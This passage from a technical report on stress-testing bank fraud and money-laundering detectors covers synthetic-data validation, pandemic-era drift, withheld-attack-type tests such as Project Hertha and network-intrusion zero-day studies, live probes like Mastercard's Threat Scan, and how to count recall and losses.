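Simulated data can also make test results seem more precise than they are. A generator trained on 1,000 payments from new accounts can produce a million, which makes the sampling error seem to vanish. In *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), Van Breugel and colleagues recommend training several generators and measuring how much the resulting accuracy estimates differ. With five or ten generators, the intervals calculated this way were narrower than intervals from resampled real data and contained the true accuracy more often. Their experiments also confirmed that training and testing a model on the same generator's output makes the model look better than it is.

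More recent work has added theory, as in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025), and more comparisons with real shifts. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered medical images to simulate other conditions, such as a different scanner. Tests on the altered images correctly predicted whether the classifier would do better or worse on real images every time for changes of scanner, and 83% of the time in another set of comparisons. Nobody seems to have shown results this good for payments, where a realistic record depends on an account's whole history.

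### The pandemic as a test case

The Covid-19 pandemic changed how almost everyone spent money, a good example of the kind of change such a simulation should have been able to forecast. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) used online card payments from a large French bank. They trained a gradient-boosting model on three quarters of the 2018 payments from each of two countries, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on payments from the 2020 dataset.

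They set the threshold so that the model flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds, which makes recall and precision equal. Both fell from 21.5% to 0.7% in one country and from 17.2% to 0.5% in the other. In the second country, a random fraud still outscored a random genuine payment 76% of the time, down from 94%. The model could still partly distinguish fraud from genuine payments, but almost all of the highest-scoring payments, the only ones investigators would see, were now genuine.

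Thimonier and colleagues name the pandemic as one cause of the fall. Fraudsters also changed their methods. The earlier and later payments came from two separate datasets, so part of the fall could come from a difference in how the payments were recorded, as with the failed join.

A bank could have separated these causes. In 2019 it could have simulated a year in which customers shopped online far more, and recorded the recall it expected. In 2020 it could have reweighted the old payments to match the new mix of shops, amounts and hours. If that lowered recall from 17% to 12%, the new mix would explain 5 points of the fall. The other 11 or 12 points would come from new behaviour within groups, new fraud or altered data, none of which reweighting can forecast.

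The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that around 35% of the 26 banks surveyed in August 2020 had seen a negative effect on model performance from the pandemic. The survey covered machine learning of every kind and did not measure how large the effects were.

When US unemployment reached 14.8% in 2020, a team might have simulated a wave of mortgage defaults, which would have been wrong. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports default rates of 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% for the earlier loans used to build the models. House prices were rising, and a relief law let borrowers postpone payments. The law also changed how lenders recorded financial distress, so the default label no longer meant quite the same thing.

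*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) similarly found that, in Brazilian credit data after February 2020, changes in whether customers repaid accounted for more of the shift than changes in who the customers were. The paper tentatively attributes this to relief from banks and credit bureaus. A crisis scenario should therefore include how governments and banks would respond.

### What a test along one dimension leaves out

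*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the Royal Bank of Canada for cheques that businesses deposit after hours. It combines a gradient-boosting model with an anomaly detector and a model of the payment network. To test whether this combination would withstand change better than gradient boosting alone, the researchers raised the share of clients with accounts younger than 18 months from 5.6% to 20.7%.

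After the shift, recall was 90.9% for the combination and 89.8% for gradient boosting, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the combination is more robust. The test included 88 frauds, of which the combination caught 80 and gradient boosting caught 79. Both had caught 83 before the shift. A difference of one fraud is far too small to show which detector is more robust, though the test suggests that neither depends heavily on account age. All the data were artificial, and Xu and colleagues warn that their models may have learned the rules used to generate the data.

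The test also kept the share of fraudulent clients at 2.57%, although Xu and colleagues say that young accounts carry more risk. If young accounts were three times as likely to be fraudulent as older ones, the shift would raise the number of frauds from 88 to about 112. The detector is allowed to flag only 3% of clients, or 103, so even a perfect detector would miss about nine frauds.

Totals can hide which customers a model's errors affect. In an artificial example in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), drift moved wrongly declined payments from some groups of customers to others while the total cost barely changed. A team should therefore report false alerts for each group as well as in total.

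Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only one dimension and suggest adding others, such as seasonal peaks and a burst of fraud in one industry. Testing these one by one would not be enough, because one change can worsen the effects of another. In the example of the bank with the student account, Christmas shopping might raise the false-alert rate from 0.4% to 0.6% for established accounts and from 3% to 6% for new ones.

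| Scenario | False alerts per million |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 6,600 |
| Student launch only | 11,800 |
| Christmas only | 11,400 |
| Both | 22,200 |

Adding the two separate increases to the starting figure would give 16,600, which is 5,600 too few. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs, so the team should begin with changes that are likely to happen together. For example, students open accounts in September, and many of those accounts will still be new at Christmas.

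## Withholding known attack types to rehearse for unknown ones

A simulated attack can only be as realistic as the people or software that made it allow. A withheld-type test uses real attacks already on file instead. For example, a bank can remove every money mule case from its training data, build a new copy of its detector from the remaining data, and count how many mules the copy flags. The mules are new to the copy, but they are real people who moved real money, so the test doesn't depend on how well a script imitates their behavior.

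### One type at a time

Suppose the bank has labelled examples of card theft, account takeover, mules and invented identities. For each type in turn, the team would:

1. Find every event and account that belongs to the type, including any that also carry another label.
2. Remove them from the training data, and from any data that helps to choose features, settings or the threshold.
3. Retrain the detector by the same method as the deployed one.
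4. Set the threshold on recent data without the type, so that the copy raises the usual number of alerts.
5. Score a later period that includes the type, and record the share flagged.
6. Put the type back and move on to the next.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) formalized this method for network intrusion detectors in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. In run *z*, the detector trains on harmless traffic *b* and all the attack types *a*₁, …, *aₙ* except *a_z*. The result of the run is the detector's recall on *a_z* alone.

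Step 4 is easy to get wrong because a retrained copy's scores fall on a slightly different scale. The old threshold might produce 700 alerts a day instead of 500, which would make the copy look better than it is.

The team also needs a comparison run with the withheld type left in the training data. If the detector catches 55% of mules when it has trained on them and 20% when it hasn't, novelty lowers the detection rate by 35 percentage points. If it catches only 22% even after training on them, mules are hard to spot with these features, and the 20% has little to do with novelty.

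Testers can withhold an attack type by deleting its events from the training data, which simulates an attack that has not begun, or by keeping the events but labelling them legitimate, which simulates an attack that has been going on unnoticed. Both tests are worth running, since the second should usually be harder and matches past data, where undetected crimes are labelled legitimate.

### How the type gets back in

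The most obvious leak is through accounts. A criminal may take over a customer's account and then use it as a mule account, so the same account appears under two attack types. If the team deletes only the payments with the mule label, the copy can still learn from the takeover payments that the account is bad. Keeping everything from one account on the same side of the split prevents this.

*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) measured how the way data is split affects fraud detection scores in enterprise resource planning systems, the software that companies use for purchasing and accounts. The stricter split kept all records of a supplier or purchase order together and tested on later records. A purely random split raised the Matthews correlation by 0.08 to 0.12. This metric measures agreement between predictions and labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

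Artificial training examples can also leak information about the test set, so a team that adds them with SMOTE must do so after splitting the data. When Mishra deliberately ran SMOTE before the split on card data, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by more than 0.15 because some of the artificial training records lay close to real test records.

Features are harder to clean. For example, a bank may have started counting how many people paid an account in the past 28 days after its first mule ring. Deleting the mules would then leave behind a feature designed to catch them, whereas the bank would have no feature designed for an unknown attack. A bank with dated records can go back to the features it had before it discovered the attack type.

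Sarhan and colleagues' results suggest that this leak could be large. They used two datasets that summarise the same captured network traffic with different features. When they withheld an attack called Fuzzers, which bombards a program with random input, a neural network caught 20% of it with one set of features and 76% with the other. As far as the paper indicates, neither set was designed around Fuzzers, but the gap shows how much a well-chosen feature can improve detection. They also dropped network addresses, port numbers and timestamps, because particular machines had launched all the attacks and a detector could have learned to recognise those machines.

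Tuning can also leak information about the withheld attacks. If the team tries fifty settings and keeps the one that catches the most mules, it has used the mules to build the model, even though none was in the training data. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* by choosing their models' settings through cross-validation on the known attacks alone and opening the test set only afterwards.

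Components bought from a supplier may have been trained on the withheld attack type. For example, a risk score trained on many banks' data could reflect mule accounts at those banks, and the bank running the test can't remove those accounts from the supplier's training data.

### What the retrained copy stands for

The bank tests a copy of the detector trained without the withheld attack types, while the deployed detector was trained on every type the bank knows about. The result therefore describes the bank's method of building detectors more than the deployed detector itself. It is good evidence for choosing between two methods or deciding whether the bank's features are too narrow. To test the deployed model against a specific future attack, the team still needs simulated events.

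The copy also has less training data. If mules made up 60% of the labelled fraud, a copy trained without them has only 40% of the fraud examples and may be worse at detecting every type. The team can check this by comparing the copy with the deployed detector on the fraud types both were trained on. If the copy does worse on those too, part of its failure on mules comes from having less data.

Some banks can't run the test at all, because a supplier built the detector and only the supplier can retrain it.

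### Project Hertha

The most detailed published example in finance is probably Project Hertha, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub's London centre ran with the Bank of England. Criminals often move money through several banks, each of which sees only its own part. The project tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all the banks, could help them find money launderers.

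BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes how the team built an artificial dataset because no suitable real one existed. Generative models trained on anonymised bank records generated a year of payments for artificial customers modelled on the British population. An agent-based simulation then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. The finished dataset had 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks, with no business accounts. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

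The detectors trained on seven typologies over the first nine months. The team tested them on the last three months, both on those seven and on three typologies whose labels it had withheld. Every detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so flagging at random would have found about 1% of the illicit ones. The main results come from gradient boosting:

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with payment-system scores |
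|---|---|---|---|
| Known typologies | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New typologies | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Overall | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The banks did slightly better than the payment system because they knew more about their customers, including their cash and card use. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a disguised identifier for each side. The operator's scores still helped the banks, especially with the new typologies. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) reports this as a 26% improvement, which is 8 percentage points in absolute terms. The banks still missed 59% of the accounts involved in the new typologies.

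The banks did best when they fed the payment system's score into their own models as an extra feature, so that the models could learn when to rely on it. Taking the higher of the two scores helped less, and using only the payment system's score was worse than ignoring it.

A 1% flagging rate is generous, because a bank with a million customers would have to investigate 10,000 accounts. Hertha's published results don't show how many of the new typologies a lower rate would catch.

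The project also tried a deep-learning model, UniTTab, that processes sequences of transactions. The BIS Innovation Hub reports these results as average precision, which combines precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Average precision | Known: gradient boosting | Known: deep learning | New: gradient boosting | New: deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
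| Payment system alone | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Banks with payment-system scores | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

A bank working alone that tested only on familiar typologies would have chosen gradient boosting, which scored 0.52 against 0.49 for the deep-learning model. On the new typologies, the deep-learning model scored almost 50% higher than gradient boosting. This is the best argument in the project for withheld-type tests, because the result would have changed which model the bank bought.

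Small differences in these figures don't mean much, because the banks' overall average precision with gradient boosting is 0.44 in one part of Hertha's report and 0.48 in another. Average precision tends to fall when targets are rarer, and three typologies supply fewer targets than seven, so the drop from 0.52 to 0.13 probably exaggerates the effect of novelty.

### How new the three typologies were

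Hertha's report lists the shape of each scheme and the warning signs that the simulation gave it. Most of what defined the withheld typologies was already in the training data:

| Withheld typology | Warning signs | Where they recur in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8, money moving in a circle | Many cash deposits, high cash deposits, similar transfers in opposite directions | High cash deposits in typology 4, opposite transfers in 3 and 6 |
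| 9, a stack, in which money passes through layers of accounts | Dealings with risky countries, a new account whose behaviour changes abruptly, rapid movement of funds | The stack itself in 3, risky countries, new accounts and abrupt changes in 4, rapid movement in 1 |
| 10, no regular shape | Large total deposits, one very large transaction, large sums exchanged with the same people | Very large transactions in 7, the same people in 6 |

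Seven of the nine warning signs have a close match among the training typologies. In typology 9, only the combination is new. The circle and the irregular network are new shapes, but a detector could find many of those accounts from their cash deposits or large transactions without detecting the shape.

All ten typologies also came from one simulator. A detector could have learned that simulator's quirks from typologies 1 to 7 and used them to find 8 to 10. The 33% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as a forecast for a really new scheme.

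However, the project used a single fixed split and never ran the detectors with labels for typologies 8 to 10, so nobody can tell how hard those typologies were to begin with. The project's anomaly detector never uses labels, so withholding them can't have hurt it, yet it found 8% of the known accounts and only 5% of the new ones. That fall of more than a third is about the same as the supervised model's fall from 48% to 31% on the same payment-system data, so the three typologies may simply have been harder to detect.

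Rotating the withheld typologies would have helped, because Hertha tested only one of the 120 possible groups of three from the ten. Average precision was close to zero for some typologies and around 90% for others, so a different group could have produced a very different headline result.

### Labelled examples or anomalies

In Hertha, supervised models detected unknown attacks better than an anomaly detector did, even though labelled examples of old attacks can't describe a new one. On payment-system data, the supervised models found 31% of the new accounts, while isolation forest found 5%. Isolation forest is an anomaly detector that splits the data at random and treats whatever ends up alone after a few splits as unusual. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

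Wilkie and colleagues got much less one-sided results on network traffic. They withheld two attacks from a dataset of about 1.8 million connections. The first was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form, and two other attacks on websites stayed in the training data. The second was Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software and has no close relative among the other attacks. They measured each detector by the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless connection, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

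| | Supervised neural network | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, average | 0.9996 | 0.77 |
| SQL injection, withheld | 0.996 | 0.72 |
| Heartbleed, withheld | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The neural network was almost perfect on the withheld attack that had similar attacks in the training data, and far worse than chance on Heartbleed, which had none. It had learned to treat traffic like Heartbleed as exceptionally safe. Its average score on the two was 0.53, and reporting only that average would hide both results. Isolation forest was mediocre on every attack except Heartbleed, whose traffic happened to look unusual.

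The disagreement with Hertha is smaller than it seems. Typologies 8 to 10 resembled examples in the training data, as SQL injection did, and the supervised model did much better in both cases. Hertha contains nothing like Heartbleed, so its finding that labels are essential holds for new combinations of familiar behaviour but may not hold for attacks that share nothing with earlier ones.

A model with a high score can still produce more alerts than people can review. To catch 95% of Heartbleed attacks, an isolation forest would have to flag 11% of harmless connections, or 110,000 in a million, while the bank in the earlier examples can review only 500.

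A detector can also use labels without relying on them completely. Wilkie and colleagues trained a model that pulls harmless events together, pushes known attacks away from them, and scores each new event by its distance from the harmless centre. The model uses known attacks only as a contrast for learning what harmless traffic looks like. It scored above 0.995 on both withheld types and needed to flag 0.7% of harmless traffic to catch 95% of Heartbleed. These results are impressive, but two withheld types are a very small sample of possible unknown attacks. The smallest attack type in the dataset has only 11 examples, so a result for one rare type can depend on a few events.

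### What network security adds

Network security researchers have run tests that withhold attack types for longer, partly because public datasets include many labelled attacks. Unlike Hertha, Sarhan and colleagues withheld each of nine types in turn. The table shows the recall of two kinds of detector on five of those types. For the random forest, it includes results with both sets of features.

| Withheld type | Neural network, first features | Random forest, first features | Random forest, second features |
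|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20% | 15% | 51% |
| Generic | 96% | 59% | 99% |
| Exploits | 90% | 94% | 59% |
| Analysis | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Backdoor | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Mean of all nine | 86% | 81% | 87% |

The means are high and close together, but they hide large changes in recall on individual attack types. The second set of features raised the random forest's mean recall from 81% to 87%, but its recall on Exploits fell from 94% to 59%. A security team that chose features by the mean would have missed many more Exploits attacks without knowing it.

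The runs also had different false-alarm rates. The random forest with the first features wrongly flagged 0.06% of harmless traffic when Fuzzers was the missing type and 0.37%, about six times as much, when Backdoor was missing. Fuzzers is probably the type most like harmless traffic, so a detector trained without it is less likely to flag harmless traffic. At an equal number of alerts, the gap between 15% and 100% might be narrower.

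Sarhan and colleagues tried to explain the misses by measuring how far each withheld type shifted the data. For every feature, they computed the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another, between the training set without the type and the test set with it. The distances explained the misses well for the second feature set, where Exploits and Fuzzers had by far the largest distances and the lowest recall. They did not explain the results for the first feature set, where Generic had the largest distance, 1.0, but the neural network still caught 96% of it. Exploits and Fuzzers both had distances of about 0.5 in that set, but recall was 90% for Exploits and 20% for Fuzzers.

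How far a withheld attack type shifts the test set is a poor guide to whether a detector will miss it, partly because a common type shifts the whole set more than a rare one that is just as strange. Distance also doesn't show why an attack is far from known ones. It may be bizarre, in which case the detector may still flag it, or it may resemble ordinary traffic, in which case the detector will miss it. A better guide would compare the new type's distance from the nearest known attack with its distance from ordinary activity.

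### Tests of "unseen" attacks that withhold less

Some published results on unseen attacks come from a different kind of test. In *GenTI*, Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) trained a language model to write rules for Snort and Suricata, two programs that block network traffic matching known patterns. They report that detection of unseen attacks rose from 45% to 87.4%, while false positives fell from 8.5% to 2.3%.

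Those figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper gives 88.4% for unseen attacks in another passage, and it gives both 98.2% and 94.2% for known attacks. The gap between known and unseen attacks, which a withheld-type test is meant to measure, is therefore either 10.8 points or 5.8.

The meaning of "unseen" is a bigger problem. Hadi and colleagues split their rules at random while keeping the same mix of attack techniques in the training and test data, so they withheld no technique. Their system also receives sample traffic from an attack before it writes a rule, then revises the rule until it works on the samples. This measures how well a defender can respond once somebody has detected an attack in progress, but not whether the defender would have noticed it in the first place.

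Mishra's benchmark comes closer, with a suite of test cases containing fraud patterns that were absent from training, and separate suites for poor data quality and gradual drift. On the new patterns, the Matthews correlation of the best detector, a combination of four tree-based models, fell by about 0.09, and the other detectors' scores fell further. But Mishra doesn't name the withheld patterns or give a result for each, so readers can't judge how new they were. The artificial part of the data contains six kinds of procurement fraud, some of them closely related. For example, training a detector on duplicate invoices makes it easier for it to detect invoices that arrive before the goods. Mishra acknowledges that real shifts may differ in kind and size from the simulated ones.

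The 0.09 loss is also about as large as the 0.08 to 0.12 that a leaky split added to scores on the benchmark's real purchasing data. A team that used a leaky split for both measurements could easily conclude that new patterns did not hurt performance.

### When a withheld type is a fair stand-in

A withheld attack type is a fair substitute for a future threat if it differs from the remaining types about as much as the future threat will differ from everything the bank knows. That is a reasonable assumption for variants and recombinations of known attacks, which probably make up most of next year's attacks. It is much less reasonable for the hijacked shopping agents described earlier, which the bank has to simulate because no past fraud in its files involves thousands of customers' own software making valid payments.

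Even for new attacks that closely resemble known ones, the test is likely to overstate how well the detector will perform. Every recorded type is there because somebody caught it, and the schemes that nobody has caught may be harder to detect. The criminals behind the withheld type also had no chance to adapt to the copy of the detector retrained without it.

A bank with long records can get a fairer result by building each detector only from what it knew before it discovered the attack being tested. Suppose it discovered money mules in 2019, a wave of takeovers in 2021 and invented identities in 2023. It could build a detector with only the labels and features it had at the end of 2020 and test it on the takeovers, then do the same with those it had at the end of 2022 and test on the invented identities. Each discovery supplies only one test, but it tests the detector on a threat that was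 new to the bank at the time.

### Choosing groups that make the test harder

Withholding one type is too easy if its relatives stay behind. The way to find relatives is to train a detector on legitimate payments and a single type of fraud, then see what else it catches. The recall figures might look like this:

| Trained only on | Card theft | Account takeover | Mules | Invented identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
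| Card theft | 70% | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| Account takeover | 50% | 65% | 10% | 5% |
| Mules | 4% | 8% | 60% | 40% |
| Invented identities | 3% | 5% | 35% | 55% |

Training a detector on card theft helps it catch account takeover, and vice versa. The same is true of mules and invented identities. If the team withholds only account takeover, a detector trained on card theft will catch perhaps half of it, which may reassure the bank. If the team withholds both, the remaining types help very little, since a detector trained on either one alone catches no more than 8% of takeovers. The second result is a better guide to how the detector would handle an attack unlike any in its training data.

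Lists of warning signs can serve the same purpose before anyone trains a model. To make Hertha's typology 9 properly new, the team would also have to withhold three typologies that share its features. Typology 3 has the same shape, typology 4 also involves risky countries, new accounts and abrupt changes, and typology 1 also involves rapid movement. That would leave six typologies for training. The resulting recall might or might not be well below the published average for new typologies, but either result would be more informative than that average.

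A sensible programme would withhold single attack types first, then pairs of related types, then whole families, such as all fraud that involves a new account. Plotting recall on the withheld types against group size shows how quickly the detector fails as its training data becomes less relevant. The comparison on types that remain in training matters more as the groups grow, because a detector that has lost most of its labelled fraud will eventually miss old attacks as well as new ones.

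## Running the test on the deployed system and counting the results

In production, data feeds supply the detector's features, fixed rules determine which payments it scores, and investigators decide what to do about its alerts. A test can include all of this or only the model, depending on where the team runs the test.

| Where | What the test exercises | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | The model, plus any rules the team copies | Privacy of the copied records, and customers whose accounts appear in the simulated crimes |
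| Parallel copy of production | Model, rules, data feeds and alert queue, plus staff if some of them review the copy's alerts | The same, plus anything the copy sends out by mistake |
| Probes of the live system | Everything, including staff | Real payments, staff time, customer records and future training data |

Most of the counting should be done with offline replay, which takes few enough resources to run thousands of times. The other two methods are for finding what the replay left out.

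### Offline replay

In a replay, the team adds simulated schemes to stored payments and scores the combined data with a copy of the deployed model. The team also runs the replay without the schemes to see which alerts the schemes caused, as with the artificial epidemics described earlier.

The team should first replay an ordinary day with nothing added and compare the scores with those the production system recorded. If a payment scored 0.31 in production and scores 0.42 in the replay, the replay is not reproducing the deployed system. The model version may differ, or the bank may have corrected a data field since.

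Testing the model alone can make the bank look better or worse protected than it is. The hijacked shopping agents described earlier spend €5 to €11 at a time. If the bank saves computing time by not scoring purchases below €30, the detector will never see these purchases, however well it recognises them in a replay. But a rule that holds every payment after an account's third new payee in a day might stop an attack that the model misses.

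Stored data also doesn't change after an alert. If the bank would have frozen a mule's account after her first transfer, her other seven transfers would not have happened, and the team should remove them before counting losses.

### A parallel copy of production

A parallel copy is a second installation of the whole system. It receives the live data plus the simulated events, but it cannot stop a payment. Data arrive late or with fields missing, as they do in production. The copy computes its own features, so the test also covers the software that computes them.

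It is worth having investigators review some of the copy's alerts. If the detector flags 65% of schemes and investigators recognise 80% of those as crimes, the bank would stop 52%. A replay without investigators would give 65%.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, starts from real incidents. Its software rebuilds cloud systems like the ones attacked, then repeats the attack on them, for instance a series of failed logins followed by a successful one. The real cloud service produces the logs, so nobody has to invent them. A bank could do something similar by sending simulated payment messages into the front of the parallel system instead of writing finished rows into its database.

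### Probing the live system

A live probe goes through the same system that handles real customers. Mastercard sells one, called Threat Scan, to the banks that issue its cards. It imitates fraudulent card payments and records how the bank's authorisation system, which approves or declines each payment, responds (Saidam, 2019, *Mastercard Launches Threat Scan to Assess Bank Fraud Exposure*). According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard*, the bank runs some software, installs a terminal and lets Mastercard use dummy card numbers. The service started with about 500 scenarios.

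Johan Gerber of Mastercard told PYMNTS that Threat Scan had already produced as many as 500 vulnerability alerts. Some of the faults were complex, but in one case somebody had switched off the cryptogram check for a security upgrade and forgotten to switch it back on. The cryptogram is a code that a chip card generates afresh for each payment. In other cases, a repair to one part of the authorisation system had broken another. Replaying payments through a copy of the model would have found none of these faults. Gerber did not say how many banks or tests were behind the 500 alerts, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

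A dummy card starts with no spending history, so a detector that compares each payment with the account's past has little to compare it with. A probe is therefore better at testing checks on parts of the payment message, such as the cryptogram, than at testing a model of customers' habits. To build up a history, the bank could make small, ordinary purchases with its dummy cards for a few months beforehand.

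Some frauds take long preparation. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes criminals who load a stolen card onto their own phone and increasingly wait a week or more before spending. A probe that loads a card and spends within the hour would test only the older version of this fraud.

American Banker's *Mastercard adds threat-scanning tool for issuers* describes Threat Scan as imitating new forms of crime before they occur. Mastercard's own statement is more modest and refers to "known criminal transaction behavior". When criminals start using a new method in one country, Mastercard can add it to the scenarios and run it against banks everywhere. For a bank that has never seen the method, this is a real test of a new threat, called an import earlier in this report. It does not cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Threat Scan also doesn't block payments, so the bank still has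 to fix whatever it finds.

Threat Scan is still on sale. Mastercard's *Securing what powers the digital economy*, a product page with figures from 2026, lists it.

Visa announced something similar, the Payment Threats Lab, in August 2019. Visa (2019) describes the Lab as an environment for finding errors in a client's processing, business logic and configuration, and its example is also a check on cryptograms. Dark Reading's *Visa Adds New Fraud Disruption Measures* (2019) adds that Visa can work through criminals' methods with the client. Visa's RL Prasad told PYMNTS that weaknesses found this way help Visa decide what to check in future. Visa's 2025 report still lists the Lab among its working tools. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) does not mention it, but that report is only six pages, so the Lab's present status is uncertain.

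Based on the published evidence, both services mainly show whether a bank's controls are switched on and properly connected. A bank needs to know that, but it doesn't establish whether the bank's model would recognise a new scheme.

Live tests can also assess staff. Mastercard's *Cyber Front* service simulates network intrusions inside a client's production environment and evaluates how the security team responds to the alerts. Mastercard says the simulations do not affect production systems.

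*WES* (2020) describes bots that Meta runs on Facebook's real infrastructure. The bots simulate users, including ones who post or look for prohibited content. They are kept apart from real users, so they can safely simulate harmful behaviour towards one another. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) describes tests of whether Meta's systems, including its classifiers, catch prohibited content. When a bot reports a post, the report enters the same review process as a real user's. The software works out the steps of each test from production logs, because writing them by hand takes experts a lot of time. Tests made this way presumably stay close to what users have already done.

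A bank could copy the isolation by creating artificial customers who can pay only one another. This would make the test somewhat less realistic, since a student whose only contacts are other artificial customers may look odd to a detector that uses network features.

### Keeping simulated events out of the bank's records

Suppose a bank sends 500 dummy payments through its live system every week, or 26,000 a year. In the earlier example, the bank labels 85 real frauds a day, or about 31,000 a year. If the dummy payments get into the training data labelled as fraud, they will make up 46% of the fraud examples, and the next detector will learn patterns specific to the simulator. If they get in without labels, they will count as legitimate, which is probably worse because the next detector will learn to treat these attacks as safe.

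The bank should keep a separate register of dummy accounts and payments, so that the program that assembles training data can discard any record listed there. Marking the simulated payments themselves as tests would ruin the test if the detector or the staff could see the mark.

Discarding the test transactions isn't enough if they have changed other customers' features. If 500 test purchases go to a real shop, they alter the shop's payment count, which may feed into the score of everyone who buys there. The bank can avoid this by using shops and payees it controls.

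A few other precautions are worth taking:

- Limit the size and number of live test payments, return the money afterwards, and give one person on duty the power to stop the test.
- Remove the parallel copy's ability to text customers, block cards, file reports with the authorities or write to shared databases.
- Tell investigators that tests happen but not when. A manager who can see the register should step in before anyone reports an invented crime to the police.
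- After the test, search for the registered accounts in customer records, fraud statistics and data sent to suppliers. A risk score that a supplier builds from many banks' data could otherwise learn from the dummy payments too.

Offline replay can also affect real customers. The mule ring in the earlier example used the accounts of ten real students. If an analyst copies the results into the bank's investigation system, those innocent students will have a record of suspected money laundering. Giving every account in the copied data a new number prevents this.

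### Why the threshold has to stay at its production value

Simulated events often score just below the production threshold, so lowering it for the test would overstate how many the deployed system catches. Suppose a bank's detector flags 10% of a scheme's payments at the production threshold, which yields 500 alerts a day. At a threshold that yields 10,000 alerts a day, it might flag 80%, but the bank would need twenty times as many investigators to review the alerts.

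Measures that average over all possible thresholds have the same fault. They can be high even when none of a scheme's payments reaches the top 0.05% that staff review.

Some banks reset the threshold every day to keep the number of alerts constant, and tests of their systems should do the same. The team should then inject only one mule ring, or at most a few, into each copy of the data. Two hundred rings in the same four weeks would add 1,200 payments a day, and even a perfect detector could not flag them all with 500 alerts.

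### What counts as finding a scheme

The main result is recall for each scenario, counted in whole schemes. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as finding a scheme. Requiring only one alert is too easy a test when a scheme has many payments. A detector that flagged 0.05% of payments at random would raise at least one alert on about 8% of mule rings, since each ring contains 168 payments. Requiring two alerts would lower that to about 0.3%. The best definition is probably whatever would lead an investigator at that bank to open a case.

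Recall is the same whether the system detects fraud early or late, so the team should also record how much money was lost before detection. The two collectors in the mule ring send a total of €17,100 abroad at the end of each week.

| Staff act on an alert | Money already abroad | Counted in recall as |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | €0 | Found |
| Day 12 | €17,100 | Found |
| Day 26 | €51,300 | Found |
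| Never | €68,400 | Missed |

The clock should stop when staff act, because an alert that waits in a queue over the weekend doesn't stop a transfer on Saturday.

An average detection time can mislead because it leaves out the schemes the detector missed. Suppose one detector finds 20 of 200 rings, all on day 2, and another finds 150, all on day 9. The first is a week faster on the rings it finds, but the average loss over all 200 rings is €61,560 with the first detector and €29,925 with the second. The team should therefore report the average loss over all schemes, found or not.

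New alerts also displace old ones when staff can review only a fixed number. If the detector gave very high scores to 8% of the hijacked shopping agents' 5,000 daily purchases, those purchases would displace 400 of the day's 500 alerts. The displaced alerts might include as many as 48 of the 60 familiar frauds the bank normally catches, though the number should be lower if the highest scores are the most reliable. The team can count the displaced alerts exactly by comparing the replays with and without the attack. A gang could even do this on purpose, using a cheap, conspicuous fraud to hide an expensive one.

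### Three families of attack

Suppose the team runs 200 independent schemes in each of three families, with these results:

| Family | Schemes found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule rings | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58% to 72% |
| Invented identities | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 36% |
| Hijacked shopping agents | 0 of 200 | 0% | At most 1.5% |

The intervals show how much the results could vary by luck, because another 200 schemes from the same simulator would not give exactly the same count. For the first two families, the interval is

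*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share found and *n* the number of schemes. With *p* = 0 this gives an interval of no width at all, as though the team had proved that the detector can never find a hijacked agent. A better method is to ask how high the true recall could be if the chance of missing all 200 is still 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1.5%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, so with only 20 schemes and no finds, the true recall could still be about 15%.

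None of these intervals allows for a simulator that makes the schemes too easy or too hard to spot.

Someone will want a single figure for all three families. The detector found 190 of 600 schemes, or 31.7%, but the team chose to run equal numbers of each, and criminals won't. If mule rings, invented identities and hijacked agents occur in the proportions 70/20/10, overall recall is

0.7 × 65% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 0% = 51.5%.

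If the proportions are 10/20/70, the weighted average is 12.5%. The interval around the unweighted average, about 29% to 35%, looks precise but contains neither figure. Running more schemes would only narrow it.

Nobody knows what share of future attacks each family will make up. The shares also depend on the detector, because gangs will move towards whichever family gets past it, in this case the hijacked agents. The team should report the three results separately. If managers insist on a total, the team should state the shares it assumed and give at least one other total based on very different shares.

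### Twenty schemes are about twenty observations

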